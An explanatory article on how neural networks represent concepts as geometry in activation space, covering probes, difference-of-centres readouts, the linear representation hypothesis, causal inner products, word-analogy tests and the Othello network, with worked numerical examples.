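# How neural networks represent concepts geometrically, and how that geometry governs learning from few examples

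## Activations, concepts and learning from few examples

An artificial neural network computes its output in steps called layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation. An activation with two numbers could be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so each is a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the layer's representation space. Representational geometry is the study of how these points are arranged, including which inputs land close together, along which lines they differ, and what shape the points of one kind form. The arrangement offers evidence about how a network tells French from English or a dog from a cat. It can also be used to predict how many examples a simple learner needs to tell two new things apart. Neuroscientists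 ask the same questions about brains, where the list holds the firing rates of neurons.

### From an input to an activation

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked mainly with ResNet50, a widely used vision network. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and its last layer before the output represents that image with 2,048 numbers. A layer computes each new number by taking a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and applying a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterward, so the same image always gives the same activation.

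A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token picks out one row of a large table, and that row is the starting activation at the token's position in the text. Every layer then changes the activation in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position by itself. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the activation after layer ℓ is

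$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{perceptron}}$$

Other authors call the same vector the hidden state or the residual stream. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that, because each layer adds its output to this vector, a vector that an experimenter adds at one layer also reaches every later layer.

*Kimi K3*, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 93 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers, according to its model card. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 930 activations. Instead of the plain sum above, Kimi K3 weights the outputs of earlier blocks of layers at each step, using at most nine sources, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

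To predict the next token, the model uses the final activation at the last position, usually after rescaling it. Every token y in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding vector u(y). The model takes the dot product of the activation h with each of these, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so it computes about 160,000 such scores for every token it writes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

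$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(x)\cdot u(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(h(x)\cdot u(y')\big)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. When one divides the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the denominator cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot \big(u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})\big)$$

The choice between two words thus depends on the activation's dot product with a difference of two vectors. Where the vectors themselves sit does not matter. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, exploit this: they subtract one and the same vector from every unembedding vector, and the model's predictions stay exactly as they were. (Some models, Google's Gemma 4 among them, squash the scores before the softmax, and there the trick needs a correction.)

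### Measuring with vectors

Suppose a network produced only two numbers per photograph, and an experimenter showed it four dogs and four cats.

| Photograph | Activation | Dot product with (6, 3) | Dot product with (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | (6, 5) | 51 | 7 |
| Dog 2 | (7, 4) | 54 | 10 |
| Dog 3 | (9, 8) | 78 | 10 |
| Dog 4 | (10, 7) | 81 | 13 |
| Cat 1 | (0, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Cat 2 | (1, 1) | 9 | 1 |
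| Cat 3 | (3, 5) | 33 | 1 |
| Cat 4 | (4, 4) | 36 | 4 |

The average dog, or the centre of the dog cloud, is (8, 6). The average cat is (2, 3).

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two centres have a dot product of 34 and lengths of 10 and about 3.6, so their cosine is about 0.94. It is this high even though the clouds do not touch, because cosine measures the angle seen from the point (0, 0), and both clouds lie in roughly the same direction from there. Subtracting the average of all eight photographs, (5, 4.5), changes the centres to (3, 1.5) and (−3, −1.5), and their cosine becomes −1. A reported cosine therefore means little unless the reader knows which point was used as the origin.

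Covariance describes the shape of a cloud. The covariance of two entries of the activation is the average product of their deviations from the mean. Dog 1 lies 2 below the dog centre on the first number and 1 below on the second, which gives a product of 2. The other three dogs also give 2, so the covariance is 2. The variance, an entry's covariance with itself, is 2.5 for both entries. Because the covariance is positive and close to the variances, the two numbers rise and fall together, and the cloud is stretched along the diagonal. The cat cloud has the same shape. With more entries, the variances and covariances form a square table called the covariance matrix. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) use this matrix in *The geometry of cognition* to find the directions in which the activity of a population of neurons varies most.

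A linear readout has a weight vector w and a threshold. It scores an activation by taking its dot product with w, and classifies the photograph as a dog if the score exceeds the threshold. The simplest choice is to set w to the dog centre minus the cat centre, which is (6, 3), and the threshold to the score of the point halfway between them, which is 43.5. This readout assigns each photograph to the nearer centre and, as the third column of the table shows, classifies all eight correctly.

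Multiplying that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix corrects for the stretch of the clouds. The resulting weight vector points along (2, −1), and with a threshold of 5.5 it also sorts all eight photographs correctly. The cosine between the two weight vectors is only 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, and the two readouts classify a new photograph at (4, 2) differently. It scores 30 on the difference of centres, which classifies it as a cat, but 6 on the corrected readout, which classifies it as a dog. The point is more than twice as far from the dog centre as any of the four dogs, but it lies exactly on the long axis of the dog cloud, the line along which dogs vary most, and well to the side of the long axis of the cat cloud.

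Most researchers fit w, typically by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. They call the fitted readout a linear probe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the fit takes account of every training activation, whereas the difference of centres uses only the two averages.

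### What counts as a concept

Researchers use "concept" in two senses. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) use it to mean a factor that one can vary in isolation. Male/female and English/French are both concepts in this sense, because one can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to "roi" without changing the sex. Sorscher and colleagues use it to mean a category with many instances. One example is the coati, a relative of the raccoon, whose instances are photographs of different coatis in different poses and light.

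Data for a factor come in matched pairs, whose difference vectors researchers can compare, while data for a category are a set of unpaired points. For example, a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious counterpart that is the same in every respect except for the bridge. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* because researchers had found a component for the bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet. They conclude that the definition by pairs does not naturally extend to it.

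Researchers usually get around the problem by contrasting the category with everything else. For *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) collected passages that contain a concept and passages written without regard to it. If the concept is a bridge, the contrast is "bridge or no bridge". This resembles a factor, but any direction computed from it depends on which passages the experimenters put in the second set.

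A familiar label can still be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues observe that one group tested "gender" by turning masculine nouns into feminine ones, while another tested gender bias with sentences about a nurse. The two groups may not have measured the same thing.

### Learning from a handful of examples

"Few-shot learning" also has two senses, and they call for different theories.

In the older approach, the network's weights stay frozen and the learner fits a new readout on top. Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained on 1,000 categories and picked 1,000 others that were not in its training data. To distinguish a coati from a numbat (a small striped marsupial), they ran a few photographs of each through the network, averaged the activations for each animal, and used the difference between the averages as the readout's weight vector.

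In the toy example, a learner that has seen only dogs 1 and 2 and cats 3 and 4 gets averages of (6.5, 4.5) and (3.5, 4.5), and so a weight vector of (3, 0) instead of (6, 3). The direction is off by 27 degrees because these few examples happen to be unrepresentative. The learner still classifies all eight photographs correctly, but in general, whether such an error in direction causes mistakes depends on the distance between the clouds and on their size and shape.

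Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the term its other sense in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, with solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and let it continue the text. The model's weights did not change. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They called this method in-context learning and related it to the older sense of the term, because in both, broad earlier training prepares the system to adapt quickly. They deliberately chose terms that left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

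Fitting a new readout to the examples creates a new weight vector but does not change the activation of the test item. When the examples are in a prompt instead, they change that activation through attention, while the unembedding vectors stay fixed. A formula for the error of a new readout therefore does not necessarily apply to prompts.

### Directions and clouds

Research on words and language models has mostly looked for directions that represent concepts. Lee and colleagues trace the prominence of this approach to a 2013 finding by Tomas Mikolov's group. In the vectors that a language model had learned for words, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so a single vector seemed to represent the change of sex. The pattern did not hold consistently. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The idea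 still spread to whole language models as the "linear representation hypothesis", which has several versions and claims that networks encode concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Park and colleagues attribute the appeal partly to its practical use, since if concepts are directions, they can be read and changed with simple algebra.

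For decades, neuroscientists recorded one neuron at a time and asked what made it fire. Bayones and colleagues name two developments that changed this. Electrodes can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and many neurons in the higher areas of the brain respond to mixtures of several things, which makes a single neuron hard to interpret. Neuroscientists therefore began to study the joint activity of the population, which is again a list of numbers. Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry* that even one picture shown repeatedly gives a cloud of points, because neurons are noisy, and that a category such as dogs gives a larger cloud that includes every breed, size and viewing angle. They call these clouds manifolds, though they concede that many do not meet the mathematical definition. Researchers in this tradition ask whether a flat boundary can separate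 the dog cloud from the cat cloud. This approach has only recently been applied to language models. For example, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat a word as the cloud of its activations in 100 different sentences.

Both lines of work subtract the centre of one cloud of activations from the centre of another. The resulting vector gives a direction and can also serve as a readout, which Sorscher and colleagues note a single neuron could compute if its incoming connections had the right strengths. This method suits learning from few examples because each centre is an average, which is usable after one or two examples. The covariance matrix, by contrast, has more than 51 million entries for activations of 7,168 numbers.

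On AxBench, the difference of centres detects concepts about as well as a fitted linear probe, despite being simpler. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 144 training passages for each concept, half of which contained it. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. The difference of centres scored 0.942 and the probe 0.940, a gap well within the noise. The test was fairly easy, though, since a classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914.

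Two readouts can sort examples equally well and still point in different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle instructions of different rank, computed a difference of centres, a covariance-corrected version and a logistic probe from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. All three separated the classes cleanly. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.02 between the difference of centres and its corrected version, 0.07 between the difference of centres and the probe, and 0.30 between the corrected version and the probe. The difference of centres was therefore nearly at right angles to the other two, compared with the 53 degrees of the toy example. Any claim about "the" direction of a concept thus has to state how that direction is defined. A successful readout also does not prove that the network itself uses the information to produce its output, as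 Lee and colleagues stress.

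## What it means for a concept to be a direction

When researchers describe the difference between male and female as a direction in a language model, they may be making any of three claims. A displacement claim is that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". A readout claim is that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers shows whether the text concerns a man or a woman. An intervention claim is that adding a certain vector to the activation turns "king" into "queen" in the output and changes nothing else, such as the language.

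A linear readout of a concept can work even when the displacements between paired words are not parallel. Suppose a network placed "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 5), "man" at (0, 5) and "woman" at (1, 0). The first number is 0 for both male words and 1 for both female words, so a readout of sex works perfectly. Yet the displacement from "king" to "queen" is (1, 5) and the displacement from "man" to "woman" is (1, −5), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. Only an intervention can show whether the network's later computations depend on the first number.

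### Parallel displacements in word analogies

Researchers usually test the displacement claim in word vectors with questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" A program subtracts the vector for "Athens" from the vector for "Greece", adds the result to the vector for "Berlin", and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reports a score of 75% on 19,544 such questions, using vectors of 300 numbers trained on 42 billion tokens.

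*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger set called BATS, with 99,200 questions about 40 relations. The same GloVe vectors, trained for the paper, scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on BATS, so the choice of questions accounts for the gap. More than half of the semantic questions in the older test concern capitals, which are easy. Gladkova and colleagues also tested a second kind of word vector, built from counts of neighbouring words. At the best settings, its accuracy was 79% for capitals and 71% for regular plurals. Its accuracy never exceeded 4% for parts and wholes (car, engine), and it was 0% for animals and their shelters (fox, den). GloVe did well and badly on broadly the same relations.

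Some of the correct answers depend little on the displacement. By convention, the program may not answer with any of the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction for vectors from word2vec, another popular method, and found that the nearest word was the starting word ("Berlin" in the example above) in 93% of cases. Linzen also tried ignoring the displacement and answering with the starting word's nearest neighbour. This solved 70% of the plurals, because a singular noun's nearest neighbour is usually its plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". Averaged over all 14 categories, this simpler method scored about 24% and the full method 60%, so the displacement does contribute something.

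Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, traced the problem to the score itself. For an example pair a and b, a starting word c and its correct partner d, the dot product that the test relies on splits into three terms:

$$(c + b - a)\cdot d \;=\; c\cdot d \;+\; (b-a)\cdot(d-c) \;+\; (b-a)\cdot c$$

Only the middle term compares two displacements. In word2vec vectors, it was almost always smaller than the first term, which measures how similar c and d are.

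Displacements can also be nearly parallel even when the word vectors don't encode the relation. Put France at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, −1). The correct pairs give exactly parallel displacements. The wrong pairs, France with Beijing and China with Paris, give (10, −2) and (10, 2), whose cosine is still 0.92 because the countries lie in one region and the capitals in another. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones. In several standard sets of word vectors, the displacements for true pairs from BATS were more parallel than those for shuffled pairs, so the regularity exists, although the analogy test measures it poorly.

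### Definitions by counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues turned the three claims into definitions for the final layer of a language model, with its activation h and unembedding vectors u(y). A concept W has two values, such as male and female, and a set of counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that value. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Male/female and English/French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word cannot switch from English to both French and Russian at once.

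A vector d_W represents the concept among the unembedding vectors if every counterfactual pair differs by a positive multiple of it:

$$u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king}) = \alpha\, d_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The factor α may vary from pair to pair, but the direction may not. Substituting this into the formula for the log of a probability ratio gives the measurement theorem in one step:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h\cdot\big(u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\; h\cdot d_W$$

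A displacement between unembedding vectors can therefore be used to read a concept from activations. The same dot product, h · d_W, also gives the log-odds for "woman" over "man" and for every other pair, up to a positive factor. A fitted probe may not find this vector. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for sex could learn to rely on signs of French, whereas d_W depends only on matched pairs.

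Intervention calls for another vector, s_W, which Park and colleagues define through pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The activations of two contexts must differ by a positive multiple of s_W whenever the second makes the female value more probable and leaves the odds for every causally separable concept Z as they were. Park and colleagues prove that such a vector satisfies

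$$s_W\cdot d_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_W\cdot d_Z = 0$$

The intervention theorem follows by multiplying out. After an experimenter adds c times s_W to the activation, the two readouts become

$$(h + c\,s_W)\cdot d_W = h\cdot d_W + c\,(s_W\cdot d_W), \qquad (h + c\,s_W)\cdot d_Z = h\cdot d_Z$$

As c grows, the odds of "queen" over "king" rise, and the odds of "roi" over "king" stay the same.

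In two dimensions, let the readout vector for female be (1, 0) and the readout vector for French be (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both the female score and the French score by 1. Adding (1, −1) also raises the female score by 1 but doesn't change the French score. The vector that changes only the female score is therefore 45 degrees from the female readout. The two would point in the same direction if the female and French readouts were perpendicular. Park and colleagues construct the causal inner product, which is meant to make the readouts of separable concepts perpendicular.

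The definitions cover a limited range of concepts because each member of a pair must be a single token, as Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Truthfulness has no such pairs, since no single token makes a sentence like "The earth is flat" untrue. A pair may also fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and are neighbours in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead use pairs of prompts, subtract the two activations in each pair, rescale each difference, and add up the results. This method accommodates truthfulness, but they assume rather than derive that the differences scatter around the concept's direction.

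### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their definitions on LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They chose 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from BATS, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rare synonyms. The number of word pairs per concept ranged from 4 for "he" and "his" to 63 for singular and plural nouns, with 11 for male/female.

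For each word pair, Park and colleagues averaged the displacements of all the other pairs for that concept and measured how far the omitted pair's displacement extended along this average. Leaving the pair out matters because including it would pull the average toward it. For example, four perpendicular displacements of equal length share no direction, but each has a cosine of 0.5 with their mean. As a baseline, the researchers projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the matched pairs extended much further along it than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats", which word vectors had also captured poorly in tests by Gladkova and colleagues.

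This is an easier test than the analogies. A pair passes if it does better than random words, even if the displacement would miss the right answer by a wide margin. Comparing with random pairs also does not rule out the effect that Fournier and colleagues described. If base forms of verbs lie in one region and "-ing" forms in another, the mismatched pair "accept" and "adding" should also pass. The projections are therefore better evidence for a direction between two classes of words than for a consistent link between correctly matched words.

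The readout test is stronger evidence because it used text that played no part in finding the direction. Park and colleagues computed the French-to-Spanish direction from 35 word pairs, such as "année" and "año". They then took its dot product with the activations for French and Spanish Wikipedia passages that were not translations of each other. As the measurement theorem predicts, the products tended to be negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages. In another experiment, they used such directions to steer the model's word choice.

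Park and colleagues acknowledge that word pairs are a noisy source of directions. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no vector of its own. The token for the French word "est" also begins "estuary" and "estrange", so its vector represents several meanings.

### Why a displacement and a readout are different objects

Software stores a displacement and a readout in the same format, as a list with one number per dimension, and researchers readily compare the two or substitute one for the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is a mistake, because the two behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose one stretches the first axis by a factor of three:

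$$h' = A h, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a linear map A triples the first coordinate of every activation and leaves the second unchanged. A displacement v = (1, 1) between two activations becomes Av = (3, 1). A readout w = (1, 1), which scores each activation by its dot product with w, has to change differently for the scores to stay the same. For example, the activation (2, 5) has a score of 7 and moves to (6, 5). The readout (1/3, 1) still gives it a score of 7, while (3, 1) would give it 23. In general, a displacement v becomes Av, and a readout w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. In this example, v and w start out identical but end up 53 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.6, although their dot product is 2 before and after.

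Such a change of coordinates need not affect what a model does. Park and colleagues show that multiplying every final activation by A and every unembedding vector by the transpose of A's inverse leaves all the scores, and hence all the predictions, the same. Training depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it does not single out one set of coordinates. The angle between a steering vector and a probe at the final layer therefore depends partly on coordinates that could have been different without changing the model's behaviour.

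Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert readouts into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that turns every readout into zero. The conversion requires an inner product. For example, the covariance matrix used to correct the readout for dogs and cats changes along with the coordinates, so the corrected weight vector transforms exactly as a readout should. The uncorrected difference of centres does not transform this way, so stretching an axis may change how it classifies the same photograph.

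How much a researcher can claim thus depends on which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a group. Yao and colleagues sort the common measurements by the largest group that leaves each of them unchanged:

| Changes that count as redescription | Measurements they leave unchanged |
|---|---|
| Any shift or invertible linear map | Number of dimensions a cloud spans; whether one subspace contains another |
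| Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Cosines, right angles, nearest neighbours |
| Shifts, rotations and reflections | Lengths, distances, the size of an intervention |

They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is "a family of claims". Researchers making any of these claims should state what kind of object the direction is, how they obtained it, what they assert about it, and which changes of coordinates it survives. One of their examples is work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added a difference of centres to the activations at full length, so the vector's length mattered. In another, they removed the activations' component along that vector, so only the line on which it lies mattered. Both experiments succeeded, and Arditi and colleagues presented the results as evidence for a single refusal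 direction, though each experiment used a different aspect of the vector.

One objection is that a trained model is one particular set of numbers, so its angles and lengths are facts about that model even if other sets of numbers might compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who wants to generalise from those facts must show that the same geometry appears when the model is trained again from a different starting point, and that researchers rarely do so.

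### Strong, weak and testable versions

The common claim that networks represent features as directions does not specify whether it covers all features or only some. Lee and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong hypothesis, that a network represents all the features it uses as linear directions, and a weak hypothesis, that it represents some of them this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues cite several, including a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

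The weak version covers only "some" features, so no counterexample can refute it, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. Such a claim can still be legitimate, and the French-Spanish readout already confirms this one. But one example doesn't show whether the next feature or the next model will fit, and researchers mostly rely on the claim for such new cases. In the survey's classification, 11 papers offer supporting examples, while nearly 40 invoke the hypothesis to justify linear methods.

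Lee and colleagues propose to replace the slogan with many small claims. Each one fixes a model, a layer ℓ, a feature f with a rule for labelling inputs, and a distribution D from which the inputs come. The model encodes the feature linearly if there are weights W and an offset b for which the average error of the readout stays within a tolerance ε set in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\text{loss}\big(W h_\ell(x) + b,\; f(x)\big)\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

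If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 95% accuracy. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate question, which researchers test by altering the representation and checking that the output changes accordingly. The information may be present even if a linear probe fails, since a nonlinear probe may still recover it.

### The Othello network

Whether a concept appears to be a direction can depend on how the concept is defined, as a small network trained on the board game Othello shows. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, with activations of 512 numbers, on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The paper then tested whether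 probes could read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes, which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes as one small network for each square, did this well. Linear probes did poorly, and the 2022 paper concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly at four of the eight points measured.

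| Probe | 1st point | 2nd point | 5th point | 7th point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of a square at that stage of the game is right 61.8% of the time. The linear probe for colour started at about that level and never rose above 75%, while the probe for mine and yours reached 99%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and suggests that this is because which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

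The gap arises because a linear probe can add features but cannot multiply them. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A probe that labels the current player's discs black is right about every disc on Black's turns and wrong about every disc on White's. Empty squares are labelled the same way on both players' turns. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 73%, averaged over a full game, which is close to what the linear probe achieved.

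Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the directions. At every layer, they added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.10 errors after they changed a disc's owner, compared with 2.72 without any intervention and 0.12 with the original experiment's more elaborate method. The count includes illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed anywhere on the board, so a vector that also affected other squares would probably have raised it.

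The vectors they added were the probe's weights, which is the substitution that Yao and colleagues warn about. Adding a readout vector to an activation always raises that readout's own score, but it can also change the scores of other readouts. Evidently this did little harm in this network. The model also doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to reach its answer. From about the middle of the game, it often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly.

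By the definition of Lee and colleagues, this network encodes mine and yours linearly at any reasonable tolerance, but not black and white. Changing the labels doesn't overturn the failed probe result, although a sceptic could object that redefining a feature after a linear probe fails makes the weak hypothesis irrefutable. Evidence beyond the probes also supports the new labels, since the interventions worked and some attention heads turned out to attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

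### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

The theorems of Park and colleagues hold only at the final layer, because the proofs start from the softmax formula, which uses the dot products of the activation with the unembedding vectors. An activation in the middle of a network still passes through several rounds of attention and nonlinear processing. The log of a probability ratio is therefore no longer a dot product of that activation with a fixed vector, and nothing guarantees that adding a vector there will leave other concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues note that they do not address intermediate layers.

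Most of the evidence comes from those layers. In the studies Lee and colleagues collected, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of a network and less well towards the end. Readouts of time and place stop improving about halfway through. For a group of traits that included hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, the best results in a 28-layer model came at layer 15. The counterexamples come most often from the last layer. The Othello network only partly fits this pattern, since its probe was still 99.5% accurate at the final point.

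Lee and colleagues suggest that one can connect the three claims at any layer. If v is a concept's displacement, adding αv to an activation raises its dot product with v by α times the squared length of v. But this is true of every vector, including a random one, and it doesn't show how the addition affects what the model writes afterwards. It also doesn't cover a fitted probe, whose weights may point in a different direction from v.

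Skean and colleagues have proposed reasons why middle layers often give better representations in general. Lee and colleagues call it an open problem why linear representations in particular should be more common there. Until someone solves it, a researcher who steers a model at layer 15 has to show by experiment that the direction works at that layer, because the theorems don't justify the choice.

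## Angles between concepts, and how many concepts fit

Researchers often use the angle between two concept directions to judge whether the concepts are related (a small angle) or independent (a right angle). The angle is evidence only if one knows which inner product defines it and what angle to expect by chance. Training does not determine the angles at a language model's final layer, so they depend on the inner product chosen. And in a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two vectors are close to perpendicular, whether or not they represent anything.

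### Angles that training leaves open

Park and colleagues prove that training leaves angles open with the kind of coordinate change that preserves every prediction. Here A multiplies the unembedding vectors, the transpose of its inverse multiplies the activations, and a constant vector β shifts the unembedding vectors:

$$\big((A^{-1})^{\top} h\big)\cdot\big(A\,u(y)+\beta\big) \;=\; h\cdot u(y) \;+\; \big((A^{-1})^{\top} h\big)\cdot\beta$$

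The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

The probabilities stay the same, but the angles change. Suppose the readout vector for female is (1, 0) and the one for French is (0, 1), and take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The female vector stays at (1, 0), but the French vector moves to (1, 1). The two were perpendicular and are now 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. Other choices of A can produce any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

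### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the angles meaningful. Any inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. They call an inner product causal if ⟨d_W, d_Z⟩ = 0 for the readout vectors of any two concepts that can vary separately, such as male/female and English/French.

One could in principle find M by measuring thousands of concepts and solving for it, but Park and colleagues use the vocabulary instead. They assume that learning that a randomly drawn word is French reveals hardly anything about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In terms of the steering vectors s_W and s_Z, the scores s_W · u and s_Z · u are then uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, this means

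$$s_W^{\top}\,\Sigma\, s_Z = 0$$

Now suppose there are d freely variable concepts, one for each dimension. Let the columns of a matrix G be their readout vectors, each scaled to length 1 under M. Because they are perpendicular under M, GᵀMG is the identity matrix, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Each steering vector must have a zero dot product with every readout vector except its own, so the steering vectors are the columns of (G⁻¹)ᵀ, up to scale. Putting these into the assumption gives

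$$G^{-1}\,\Sigma\,(G^{-1})^{\top} = D^{-1} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Sigma = G\,D^{-1}G^{\top}$$

for some matrix D that has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If D is the identity, then Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the inner product takes its practical form:

$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,v$$

The derivation does not determine D. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and perpendicularity fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, which leaves d numbers undetermined, or 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. Setting D to the identity means assuming that every concept's score varies equally across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing it. Another D would keep these d concepts perpendicular but could change the angles between other vectors.

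The practical form does remove the dependence on coordinates. If the unembedding vectors in the example above had the identity as their covariance, A changes it to

$$A A^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (AA^{\top})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

and with this inverse, the inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is again zero. Software gets the same result by whitening: it multiplies every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the vocabulary equal variance in all directions, and then uses ordinary dot products.

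### Twenty-seven concepts and "Long live the"

Park and colleagues computed this inner product for every pair of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, except within groups of related concepts, such as the ten that concern verbs and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises all nouns.

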